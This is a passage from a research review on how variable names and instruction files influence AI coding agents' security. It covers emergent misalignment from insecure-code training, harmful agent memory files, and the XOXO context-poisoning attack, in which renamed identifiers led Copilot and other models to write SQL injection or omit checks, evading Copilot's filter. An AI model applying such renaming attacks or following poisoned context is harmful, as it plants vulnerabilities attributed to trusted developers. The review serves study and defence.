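Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that models learn to infer what kind of document they are reading because documents are coherent, and predicting the next words well requires this inference. After training on artificial documents, their small models could pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

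In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this idea numerically. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular character, such as a narcissist, would. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. The researchers fitted a simple version of the formula in which the only two options were the character and everything else. Its predictions for conditions left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. Each extra example counted for less than the one before. This is good evidence that the formula can describe a model's behaviour, although other processes could produce a similar curve, and answering questions about personality is very different from writing code.

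A model might also settle on the most probable option instead of averaging over all of them, a possibility that *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) discusses. In the invented example, the chance of hashing would then jump from 5% to 90% as soon as the security-minded project became more likely than the other.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found evidence against a strictly Bayesian reading. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the next result. If it first generates results for more patients, its prediction should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. In simple artificial versions of this test, the predictions of models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 sometimes drifted. The test applies only to data whose order does not matter, which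 excludes source code, and the models are old. Even so, it is safer to say that a model acts as if it estimated the kind of project than to say that it actually does the calculation.

### Inference about the author, and the names that Betley removed

Training examples can also act as evidence about who is writing. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure or when insecure code was presented as educational.

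Anthropic's *persona selection model* explains such results by what the behavior implies about the assistant's character. Someone who slips flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious assistant more probable. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it is only obedience. *The persona selection model* cites experiments in which adding such a request to the training prompts prevented the broad misalignment. One of the papers on this technique, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reuses Betley's code examples.

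Names could interfere with an experiment of this kind. A variable named `backdoor_port`, for example, would reveal the author's intention, and the model might learn from the name instead of from the flaw. Betley and colleagues reportedly removed examples with suspicious variable names before training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one insecure-code example in which the user's unfinished program already refers to a pattern with an ordinary, even reassuring name, `allowed_urls`, and the assistant has to define it. The assistant's pattern does not check where an address ends, so it also accepts `a.mycompany.com.attacker.net`, which belongs to somebody else.

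If the filter worked, unrequested flaws in the code were enough to cause the misalignment without incriminating names. But the filter was a precaution and did not measure what names contribute. That would require training on the same flawed code with ordinary, reassuring and incriminating names. The result is hard to guess, because `backdoor_port` might make the author look malicious, while `injection_demo` might make the code look like a lesson, and the educational version of the data did not cause misalignment.

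Later work shows that cues in the context can affect how often a model gives misaligned answers after this kind of training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when the system prompt was about coding. The cue was a whole instruction, so it is unclear whether an identifier could have a similar effect.

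Inference about the author may not be the full explanation either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with ordinary models playing toxic characters, and the two groups gave different patterns of answers about moral values. The paper suggests that the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct.

### Recall of memorised code

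A familiar name may work like a search term that retrieves code from the model's training data. If so, whether the output is secure depends on the retrieved code, and renaming should matter only for code the model was trained on. This explanation fits an experiment by Le and colleagues, in which GPT-4o repeated outdated outputs less often after renaming.

Some current models can reproduce a lot of public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to build whole programs from scratch, each based on a public project, and measured their overlap with the originals in runs of 12 tokens. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the overlap exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each. Eight other models never reached that level. The study did not vary the names, so it does not show that names trigger this recall.

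*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to isolate recall. It uses TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. A checking program can confirm that a renamed description still allows exactly the same behaviour. Renaming seemed to hurt Claude Opus 4.8, whose success rate on 111 tasks fell from 28.3% to 18.2%.

Most of this drop came from the grading. In 78 of the tasks, the checker looked for at least one exact name that the task description never mentioned. A model can guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not its random replacement, `Octvcq`. Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behaviour alone, which was possible for 90 tasks. Opus scored 38.4% with the original names and 35.3% with the new ones, a difference that chance could explain, and GPT-5 scored 10.9% with both sets of names.

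To control what the models had seen, the researchers split the tasks in half and trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. Training on a task raised the success rate by 7.6 percentage points with the original names and by 4.2 with new ones. We would expect a larger gain with the original names if they help a model recall tasks it has seen, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

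The effect is clearer in the probabilities the model gave to the correct text. Training on a task raised these probabilities, and renaming identifiers removed about half of that gain. On tokens outside the renamed identifiers, such as keywords and operators, renaming still removed almost a quarter of the gain. This is strong evidence that a familiar name helps a model recall the text around it.

Recall cannot fully explain the effect, because renaming also lowered Qwen's success by 4.9 points on tasks that were new to it. Success for Gemma 4 31B, trained the same way, fell by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. All these results concern correct behaviour rather than security. If a model remembers insecure code, renaming might even lead it to write safer code by making the insecure code harder to recall.

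### Imitation of local style

A model continues patterns, so it may copy a prefix simply because the surrounding code uses it. If so, a project full of `untrusted_` variables would lead the model to write more of them, but the model would hash passwords more often only if nearby code did something similar.

Sun and colleagues found that agents copied specific flaws from nearby code, while unrelated flaws had little effect. This favours imitation over inference about the project as an explanation. But the researchers changed the code and not just its names, so the finding shows how agents respond to examples of a flaw rather than to a naming style.

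### Loss of confidence on unusual text

Names like `Octvcq` are rare in a model's training data, so they may make its predictions less certain and its mistakes more frequent. If so, any rare name should do harm, whatever it means, and the mistakes should go in no particular direction. This could explain Qwen's losses on unfamiliar tasks. It is less convincing for Opus, which scored 35.3% with random strings and 37.7% with meaningful replacements in the behaviour-based grading, though not on exactly the same tasks.

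In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) examined the direction of the mistakes. They wrote 45 short Python functions and changed a name or comment in each to contradict the code, such as by replacing "even" with "odd". These changes lowered four small models' accuracy at predicting the functions' outputs by 20 to 44 percentage points.

Many of the wrong answers matched the false cue, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the "odd" function returns only True or False, so any wrong answer about it must match the cue. The researchers also kept only functions whose conflicts affected at least one of the models, which exaggerates the drop. When the models wrote tests for the functions, 18% to 42% of the expected results followed the misleading source, and 9% to 23% were wrong in some other way.

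Abdelsalam and colleagues also traced the conflict inside the models. They ran a model on both versions of a function, copied its internal state at one token and one layer from one run into the other, and measured how far the preferred answer shifted. In early layers, the changed word had the most influence. In middle layers, a few other tokens did, such as the `0` in the test for even numbers, and in late layers, the last token before the answer did. A false cue therefore affects the answer through a fairly specific path, which a general loss of confidence would not obviously produce.

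### What models represent about a variable besides its name

All four explanations would matter less if models could work out what a variable does and relied on that. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for this information inside five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used eleven variable roles that the researcher Jorma Sajaniemi had defined for studies of human programmers. This loop contains two of them:

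```python
total = 0
best = prices[0]
for price in prices:
    total += price
    if price < best:
        best = price
```

`total` is a "gatherer", which accumulates values, and `best` is a "most-wanted holder", which keeps the best value so far. Renaming the variables would not change these roles.

The researchers trained probes to detect each role from a model's internal state, much as Sternfeld and colleagues did for security. The probes reached an average AUC of about 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing, on 4,238 pairs of variables in which only one had the role. The role labels are approximate because an automatic tool assigned them, and a check by hand showed that it missed about a third of the roles.

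Replacing a variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' AUC by just 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. The AUC of a simple classifier given only the name fell from 0.60 to 0.49. The models therefore hold information about a variable's role that does not depend on its name. Renaming still changed the probes' yes-or-no decisions for about one variable in nine. The test left all other names and comments in place and did not include misleading names, so it provides little evidence about code in which every name is wrong.

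The probes do not track behaviour perfectly either. When an edit to the code removed a variable's role, the probes scored the original version higher 81% to 88% of the time. But they still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role.

Vasson and colleagues then tested whether the models use this information when they write code. They removed the part of a model's internal state most closely associated with a role and asked for solutions to short Python problems. Across three Gemma models, the role disappeared from the solution in 244 of 387 cases, but the program passed its tests in only 21 of them. Removing randomly chosen parts did about as well by that measure. Strengthening a role also had weak effects. When the researchers searched for a strength that did not make the programs less correct, the best choice was no intervention in 10 of 11 combinations of model and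 role.

A probe can read a variable's role from a model's state, but nobody has shown that the model uses that information when it writes code. Names could therefore still influence the code even when the model's state contains the variable's role.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Suppose a model has to write a function that saves a new user's password, in a project that contains no other code for passwords. The researchers prepare two such projects, one from the model's training data and one written after its release. They then rename the variables that hold outside input in three ways: with the prefix `untrusted_`, with an equally rare prefix that has no link to security, such as `harvest_`, and with random strings. The explanations predict different results:

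| Explanation | `untrusted_` | `harvest_` | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about the project | More hashing in both projects | Little change | Depends on which projects use such names |
| Recall | Less remembered code, in the old project only | The same | The same |
| Imitation of style | Prefix spreads to new code, no extra hashing | The same | Odd names spread, no extra hashing |
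| Loss of confidence | More mistakes of all kinds | About as many | Most mistakes |

A name such as `password_hash` would spoil the comparison because it specifies what to store. The tests would have to run the program without looking up any renamed identifiers, or they would have the same grading problem as in *ALIAS*. Researchers could also check the formula by counting how often the prefix occurs in projects that hash passwords and in projects that don't, then comparing the predicted rise in hashing with the actual rise.

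None of the studies described here ran such an experiment on security. Recall has the most direct support, because Bisharat and colleagues controlled what their models were trained on. The idea that models use identifiers to draw inferences about the project remains untested, as does the idea that imitating a naming style changes security. Unfamiliar names measurably worsen at least one model's performance on new tasks, but the cause could be lower confidence or the loss of helpful words. Shen and colleagues consider word associations from training a plausible cause of their Face/Off results, but say that the results do not identify a mechanism inside the model.

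## Can names and conventions steer coding agents towards safer code?

In a small 2026 experiment, the research group Antimemetic AI added the prefix `secure_` to four function names, and coding agents built password storage that nobody had asked for. Nobody has run the full experiment that would show why a name changes a program. If a prefix can change what agents build, names might be an easy way to get safer software, but only if the resulting code is harder to attack. Names would also need some advantage over simply asking for secure code.

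### The prefix experiment

Jonathan Eicher and Rafael Irgolič founded Antimemetic AI to study how existing code influences the agents that work on it. Their Manifund funding application, *emergent misalignment and memetic replication in multi agent codebases*, proposes "vaccines": comments, names and folder structures meant to protect agents from harmful influences in the code. The group therefore had a stake in finding that names matter. Eicher calls the vaccine approach passive because it should keep working when a project's owner no longer controls which agents edit the code.

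In the experiment, agents built a document-management program in three steps: a basic version and two extensions. A fresh agent carried out each step, with only the existing code as context. The program started from four functions, whose names the researchers prefixed with `secure_`, `safe_`, `unsafe_`, `lazy_`, `energetic_` or nothing. Three runs of each of these six conditions gave 18 programs and 54 agent tasks. The instructions for the two extensions were identical in every condition and contained no prefix, so the later agents could learn of it only from the code.

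In all three `secure_` runs, the agents added password fields, although the task never mentioned logging in. They hashed the passwords with bcrypt, which is deliberately slow to hinder attackers who try many guesses. None of the other 15 runs did this. Such a clean split would rarely happen by chance, but three runs per prefix is very few.

The `secure_` programs were also generally more defensive. With `safe_`, the agents wrote their own hierarchy of error types, which suggests that they took "safe" to mean "does not crash" more than "resists attackers". With `energetic_`, they wrote more code that runs in the background and more decorators, which wrap a function in extra behaviour. The agents apparently found some meaning even in a prefix with no obvious connection to a document manager.

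According to Antimemetic AI's summary, every prefix led to its own kind of program, but the summary doesn't describe the programs that `unsafe_` or `lazy_` produced. Both prefixes matter for security. If `unsafe_` made agents careless, a team that uses the word as a warning could get worse code around it, but if it made them careful, a warning might work better than a reassuring name. The summary also doesn't name the model, so we can't tell how far the result applies to other agents.

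The prefixes did not change the code's cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through it. The group concludes that the names affected what the agents built but not how complicated each piece was.

### Where the prefixes spread and where they stopped

Agents also extended the naming pattern to their own functions. For example, after seeing `secure_create_user`, an agent named a new function `secure_upload_document`, although its instructions contained no prefix. The agents seem to have been imitating the local style.

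When an extension added a new part of the program with a different structure, the agents usually did not carry the prefix into it. The exception was `energetic_`, which they carried over in two of three runs. A team that relies on a prefix to protect a whole project should therefore expect gaps, most likely in new components, where agents cannot learn from earlier code what to check.

The group ran the experiment because of an earlier observation about how vocabulary develops in software projects. It had compared the identifiers at each stage of a project with those in the latest version, giving more weight to distinctive words. In the agent-written project Gas Town, the similarity jumped from 8% to 81% with a single code change. In OpenClaw, also agent-written, the vocabulary changed by less than 1% over 600,000 lines. In projects by human programmers, the similarity rose unevenly but roughly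 linearly. The group takes this as a hint that early word choices strongly affect the finished program.

That conclusion needs more support. Similarity to the latest version has to reach 100% eventually, and a single change that adds most of a project's code would cause a jump like Gas Town's regardless of how the agents handle names. The group points out that the projects also differ in age and number of contributors. But if the pattern is real, the first names in an agent-written project matter more, because nobody is likely to replace them later.

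### Were the `secure_` programs more secure?

The summary includes no security tests, such as attacks on the 18 programs or scans for vulnerabilities. The experiment therefore shows that a prefix can change what agents build, but not whether the result is safer.

The passwords illustrate the difficulty. Hashing them was right if the program needed accounts. But if a company already handles logins through a central service, the new fields create a second set of credentials to protect. The fields also don't protect documents unless the program checks the password before it hands one over, and the summary covers only the fields and the hashing. A login page also gives attackers a new place to try stolen passwords.

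The passwords may also have a simpler explanation than an inference about the whole project. The name `secure_create_user` is close to a request for passwords, since they are the most familiar way to make a user account secure. If the first agent added them, it may just have been following a request that contained the word "secure". It would be more interesting if a later agent added them after seeing the prefix only in the code. To test the simpler explanation, researchers could put the prefix on functions unrelated to users and check whether passwords still appear.

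Defensive code is not necessarily more secure either. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 200 tasks. One prompt listed weaknesses relevant to the task and told the model to reason about them first. In C, the programs written with this prompt were 22% longer in total than those written from a plain request, but static analysis found 83 vulnerabilities in them instead of 74. The rate per line hardly changed. The models evidently wrote more code without removing the flaws the analyser could detect.

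### Asking for secure code

There is much better evidence for adding a sentence to the prompt than for using a prefix. The one-sentence request that Wu and colleagues tested clearly helped three of four models and barely changed the share of working programs. The improvement depended on the type of flaw. With the request, about half of these three models' programs were both working and secure in tasks involving unsafe loading of saved data, file paths or memory errors. The share stayed very low for leaks of private information and for flaws that let an attacker choose which addresses a server contacts. Wu and colleagues comment that a reminder does not make an agent consider which data to withhold or which destinations to refuse. A vague prefix such as `secure_` would presumably have the same weakness.

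A longer instruction also helped in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment with 400 web applications. A fixed paragraph based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, cut reported security findings by about a third, and the reduction was about the same for both coding tools in the study. Some serious findings concerned the outside packages that the applications used, so even a justified protection such as password hashing can introduce a risk through the library that provides it. The study recommends naming specific libraries that do not bring in a chain of further packages. It predicts that this would remove almost all of the serious findings about packages, but did not test this.

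Other studies found less benefit. Kharma and colleagues also tried the plain request "Write a secure code for" the task, but none of their prompts significantly reduced the number of vulnerabilities. The prompts only changed which types occurred. The analyser found just 74 vulnerabilities in the 1,000 C programs from the ordinary prompt, so the tests could easily have missed a modest improvement. The models were also several generations old, so the result does not contradict Wu and colleagues.

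Giving a model specific information seems to help more than giving it a role. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested five other models on 1,126 coding requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. Telling a model to act as a security researcher did not reliably help. Giving it a static analyser's findings on the earlier code worked best for most models. However, the study's main score is the average severity of the vulnerabilities found. A prompt that doubles the number of minor flaws can improve this average, so the score does not show which prompt produced the most secure code.

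Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, studied the commands agents run as well as the code they write. In their 93 software setup tasks, an insecure step might give every user full control of a file or put a password into a script. When agents repeated their insecure steps with a general security reminder, they fixed about 65% of them. With an explanation of the specific problem, they fixed 70%. Results varied far more between models than between methods. GPT-4.1 corrected at least 95% of its insecure steps with every method, while Claude 4 Sonnet corrected about half.

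These rates probably overstate the effect of the reminders. An agent that repeats a step may choose a secure option the second time by luck, and none of the three methods the researchers compared simply repeated the step without a reminder. Another AI model judged whether the steps were secure, and it had missed 7 of the 18 insecure steps in a sample that people had labelled.

### When security costs working code

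In the BaxBench benchmark, a model writes the server side of a web application and researchers then attack it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared the benchmark's standard prompt, which does not mention security, with one that included written security requirements. Among working programs, the share that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86% when the model answered in one go. It rose from 70% to 83% when an agent wrote the program with the web framework FastAPI, and from 75% to 84% with Flask.

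These figures suggest a clear success, but fewer of the programs worked. The counts of working programs below follow from the percentages and from the number that were both working and secure:

| Setup | Working, standard prompt | Working, with requirements | Working and secure, standard prompt | Working and secure, with requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers in one go | 26 | 21 | 17 | 18 |
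| Agent, FastAPI | 23 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Agent, Flask | 24 | 19 | 18 | 16 |

Each setup produced five fewer working programs, and the number of programs a user could safely deploy stayed about the same. With only 28 tasks, none of the differences in the last two columns is statistically significant, so the requirements might help or hurt slightly. Some programs also rejected the inputs that the attacks needed, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those programs had the flaw.

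Zhao and colleagues kept their security prompts short because more elaborate ones might further reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. Wu and colleagues saw no such loss with their single sentence. Perhaps a short reminder leaves an agent free to choose protections that fit the task, while a long list of requirements leads it to write code that rejects legitimate input. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this. The more defensive `secure_` programs could also reject legitimate input.

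### Optimised prompts

A person writing a reminder has to guess what a model will get wrong. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the process by collecting a model's mistakes and rewriting its system prompt until the model made fewer of them.

The method starts by collecting ordinary requests that lead to insecure code. A model turns entries in the CWE catalogue into coding tasks, removes any mention of attacks, and gives each task to the model under test. The static analyser Semgrep checks the answers, and the method keeps only the tasks that produced at least one flaw. This gave 20 tasks for each of 25 types of flaw. Half of the tasks were used to build the prompt and the other half for testing.

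The next step turns these tasks into a large and varied collection. A model rewords a task, and the software estimates how often the new version leads to vulnerable code. If the new version fails at least as often as the old one, it becomes the starting point for the next rewording. If it fails less often, it replaces the old version only with probability

$$\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(\text{new})}{p_{\text{fail}}(\text{old})}$$

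A version that fails 20% of the time would have a 50% chance of replacing one that fails 40% of the time. Occasionally accepting a less risky version keeps the search from returning to the same few extreme prompts. The search produced 80,000 prompts.

In the last step, an optimiser tests a system prompt on these tasks. GPT-5.4 is given the flaws Semgrep found, with their line numbers, and generates a revised prompt intended to work better. The optimiser keeps promising versions and repeats the process.

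The optimised prompts reduced the rate of vulnerable code on the test tasks by up to 48%, depending on the model, while about as many programs passed their functional tests as before. On 203 tasks adapted from real conversations with coding agents, the prompts raised the rate of code that both worked and had no detected flaws by up to 13.5%.

The comparison with ordinary reminders is less impressive than it looks. Einstein and colleagues report that models produced vulnerable code 23% of the time even when asked to write secure code. But the basic "secure" prompt told the model to write production code and disable debugging output. Only the stronger version explicitly asked for secure code and mentioned a check for CWE flaws, although some tasks did include phrases such as a request to sanitise input. The 23% is also not an everyday rate, because the tasks were chosen for having already caused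 a flaw.

Semgrep both guided the optimisation and graded the result, so a prompt could improve its score partly by steering a model away from code that Semgrep flags. Attacking the finished programs would be a better test. The experiments covered only single answers in Python, and a prompt optimised for one model may not suit another. The paper gives the average cost of optimisation as $150, although its figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million come to $750. Either sum is small for a company, but far more than the cost of adding one sentence to a prompt.

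The optimised prompts helped with almost every type of flaw. One exception was missing authentication, where a program performs a sensitive action without checking who requested it. Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication is part of the design of a whole application, which a single file may not capture. The `secure_` prefix seemed to influence this kind of design decision, so it is worth testing on programs that need authentication, with an attacker who tries to read a document without logging in.

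### Conventions in instruction files

Many projects now contain a file of standing instructions for agents, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. The agent program loads the file at the start of each session, so a rule in it persists across sessions much as a name in the code does, and the team can use the rule to state exactly what it wants.

Few teams use these files for security. *Agent READMEs* (Li and Kashiwa, 2025) examined 2,303 of them from 1,925 projects. About 76% explained how to run the tests and 71% gave implementation details, but only 14.8% specified anything about security. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes sample instructions that a team can copy, such as checking the format and length of user input and keeping data separate from database queries. It recommends copying only the relevant parts, because an AI may otherwise write unnecessary or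 even incorrect code to guard against attacks that cannot happen. The passwords in the prefix experiment could be an example of such code, but a team can't narrow the meaning of `secure_` the way it can edit a rule.

Agents read and follow instruction files such as AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that the instructions led agents to test more thoroughly and explore more of the project, but did not significantly raise the share of tasks they solved. The study measured whether the code worked, not whether it was secure, so a security rule might still be worthwhile. The paper on the experiment with 400 web applications recommends adding its security paragraph to instruction files by default, although the experiment tested the paragraph only as part of the prompt.

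One small experiment did measure how such a file affects security, using files meant to do harm. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, wrote instructions that present safety checks as bad engineering. Under these instructions, the component that first receives data should validate it, and all later functions should trust it. One version recommends this approach, while the other insists on it and describes every redundant check as a betrayal of the architecture. Claude Code and OpenCode, a second agent program run with two different models, each completed up to 36 tasks in C and C++ projects with each version and without any file.

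Changes in the share of secure answers ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, and four of the six were increases. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two answers was secure. The secure answer was the one written with the harmful file in 15 of those 30, which is consistent with random variation. Each task ran only once per condition, so a change of fewer than six tasks can't be distinguished from chance, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

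The agents noticed the files. Claude Code mentioned its file in about two thirds of its final messages, and in one it explained that it had left out extra checks, as the file's instructions required. That code was insecure, while the version written without the file was secure. The other two models mostly mentioned the file only in their reasoning, which a user may never read. In 18 sessions, a model described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but the code was still less secure than the answer written without a file in three of these sessions, and more secure in two.

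If several hundred words of explicit advice against safety checks had no measurable effect, a one-word prefix may not have much effect on ordinary code either. But agents may resist harmful advice and still follow a cue that agrees with their training. Conventions can also affect safety by directing agents to imitate existing code. Sun and colleagues found that an instruction to follow the project's style made agents copy more of its flaws. In a project with good code, the same instruction should help, so a team would be wise to fix its old code before telling agents to imitate it.

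### What a name can do that a reminder cannot

One advantage of names over reminders in a prompt is that nobody has to remember to add them. They stay in the code when a new employee, another company's agent or an automated job takes over, and when somebody copies a function into another project without copying the instruction file. Agents may also come across them at a useful moment, while searching the code. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) studied agents in real projects and found that 71% of their searches referred to something functional, such as a file format, while only 9% referred to a security concept. An agent that searches for "upload" will find `secure_upload_document`, but probably not a separate page of security advice.

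However, a name can influence only agents that open the relevant code. In the same study, agents saw the protective function they needed in 27% to 36% of runs. When the project contained an insecure example, they saw it in 43% to 51% of runs. Agents that saw the protective function had 2.4 times the odds of writing secure code, although agents that search more carefully may also write better code. Models sometimes failed to use the right function even when they had seen it. When the researchers supplied security-relevant code, the number of protective functions that models ignored or misused rose from 10.7 to 21.3 per 100 answers, because there were more of them to get wrong. An instruction file at least reaches every agent that supports it, regardless of which files the agent opens.

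A broad prefix such as `secure_` is also vague. It could mean that a function checks permissions, encrypts its output or cleans its input, and an agent that needs one of these may assume that a function with the prefix has already done it. A name such as `require_owner` is more specific, and a reviewer can check whether the code matches it. Its effect on agents is untested, but they seem less likely to misunderstand it.

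False assurance is a serious risk because agents copy prefixes to new functions. The agent that named a function `secure_upload_document` was continuing a pattern, and nothing in that process confirmed that uploads were safe. After a few extensions, a project could contain dozens of functions marked as secure that nobody has examined. Reviewers could then overlook flaws because of the name, as they might with `securelyStoreTokens`, and later agents would read the same label. Nobody has measured whether this happens. If it does, the harm to review could considerably outweigh any slight improvement the prefix makes to new code.

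OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a malicious contributor, or the agent itself, can change an instruction file and so influence all later work. But reviewing one file whenever it changes is much easier than watching thousands of identifiers.

Names and instructions don't force an agent to do anything. *The VibeSec Reckoning* distinguishes suggestions, such as asking an agent to write tests, from gates, such as a build tool that rejects untested code. A team worried about SQL injection can make its build fail whenever a program joins text into a query, whatever the function is called. Einstein and colleagues found that such checks also combine well with better prompts. When they sent flawed code back to the model with the line numbers of the problems, a few attempts with the optimised prompt left fewer flawed programs than 30 attempts with ordinary prompts.

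No study has yet compared a prefix, a reminder and an instruction file on the same tasks. For now, a sentence asking for secure code is the better first choice, since it takes almost no effort to add and has raised the share of working, secure code in a large test with real attacks. Ryan Kidd, who recommended Antimemetic AI's project to a funder and is a friend of its founders, wrote on Manifund that steering agents through the codebase may be less effective than methods that target the agents directly.

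## Can an attacker use names to make AI write vulnerable code?

If the prefix `secure_` can lead agents to add password hashing, other names might lead them to leave out a safety check. Suppose a contributor to a shared project only renames one function. The program behaves as before and the tests pass, so the change looks harmless to a reviewer. Later, a colleague asks an AI assistant for a new feature. The assistant reads the renamed function in its context and omits a check it would otherwise have included. The project's history lists the colleague, not the contributor, as the author of the vulnerable code.

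*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls this cross-origin context poisoning, because the assistant mixes code from people the victim trusts with code from people the victim perhaps shouldn't. It differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a file or web page, because a renamed function contains no instructions for a filter to find. The researchers, from Columbia and Stanford, also surveyed seven coding assistants. All gathered context automatically, and none let users view, limit or log what they gathered.

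The attacker needs permission to change the shared code, has to guess what the victim will ask for, and needs access to the same assistant to find out which names work. These requirements are demanding, but an insider or somebody with a stolen account could meet all three. Such a person could also add insecure code directly, but a reviewer has almost no reason to reject a renaming.

### The Copilot demonstration

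Štorek and colleagues demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot in a web application built with the Python framework Django. They renamed one variable from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES` and asked Copilot to write a search page. With the old name, Copilot used Django's query functions, which protect against SQL injection, but after the change it pasted the visitor's text into the query. The result was the same in repeated sessions and when the researchers imported the variable from another file.

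Copilot already had a filter meant to block vulnerable suggestions, and the code got past it. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub before publication, and their later tests suggest that GitHub has fixed this specific attack. The demonstration proves that renaming can have this effect in a real product, but it doesn't measure how often that happens, because the researchers chose the pair of names after experimenting.

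### Eight models under attack

The main experiment tested eight models, the newest from April 2025. Each model had to write a short Python function, with three randomly chosen functions from the same set of tasks in its context. An automated search then renamed identifiers in the context until the model answered incorrectly or the search reached its limit.

Štorek and colleagues tested bug attacks on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into one that failed at least one test. They tested vulnerability attacks on the security benchmark CWEval, where an attack succeeded if the new answer still worked but failed a security test. The last column of the table gives the average number of requests to the model per vulnerability attack.

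| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Codestral 22B | 78.7% | 99.4% | 62.6% | 2,927 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 66.7% | 2,984 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 85.7% | 96.4% | 64.0% | 3,239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 54.0% | 3,719 |
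| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 3,813 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.6% | 75.4% | 27.7% | 5,839 |

The paper reports average success rates of 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities. These averages count each of the six open models twice, once for each of two search methods, and each of the two commercial models once. Counting every model once hardly changes the averages.

The vulnerability percentages come from very few tasks. Before any attack, the models gave working, secure answers 36% to 52% of the time, always in steps of four points, which implies a benchmark of 25 tasks. GPT 4.1 therefore started with 12 good answers and lost six under attack, while Claude started with ten and lost four. With six successes in 12 attempts, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 80%.

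The success rate also counts only answers that were good before the renaming, and the search left out bad answers that a renaming might have fixed. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the share of vulnerable code rose by 50 percentage points.

In the prompt, the researchers instructed the models to follow the naming and style of the functions in the context and to reuse those functions where possible. They consider their set-up conservative because three unrelated functions are much less context than a real assistant collects. But the instruction probably increases the renamed code's influence on the models. Sun and colleagues found that a similar instruction had this effect with insecure code elsewhere in a project. Without a run that omits the instruction, nobody can tell how much of the attack's success depends on it.

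### Most of the flaws were missing checks

The attacks produced 17 types of vulnerability. In the three cases that Štorek and colleagues describe in detail, the model wrote sensible code but left out a precaution. In one, GPT 4.1's code no longer checked for line breaks in text that it placed in a web server's response, and without that check an attacker can add forged headers. In another, Claude's code no longer escaped a username before displaying it on a page.

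In the third case, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that redirects visitors only to addresses within a given domain. With the original context, its check amounted to this:

```python
host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)
```

After the renaming, it amounted to this:

```python
host.endswith(domain)
```

If the domain is `example.com`, the second version also accepts `attackerswebsiteexample.com`, which anybody could register. A reviewer could easily overlook the missing dot, especially since the code works for every legitimate address.

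The renaming behind this mistake had no apparent connection to it. In a function that writes text to a temporary file, the parameter `results` had become `adapter_mode`. The other two cases are similar. The model is therefore unlikely to have drawn a wrong conclusion from the meaning of the new name. A better explanation may be that two versions of the check were almost equally likely, so any small change could switch the output from one to the other, as with the random typos that Sternfeld and colleagues tested.

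Many of the ordinary bugs were also subtle. On 22 tasks, the strongest open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, produced code that failed only one test. Claude, for example, wrote a polynomial derivative function that failed only when the input had exactly one number.

### Why the worst case says little about a typical renaming

An attack success rate shows how often the search found at least one harmful renaming among all those it tried. A programmer who renames a variable for ordinary reasons tries only once. If each renaming independently has a probability *p* of making the answer vulnerable, the chance of finding at least one harmful renaming in *n* attempts is:

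$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

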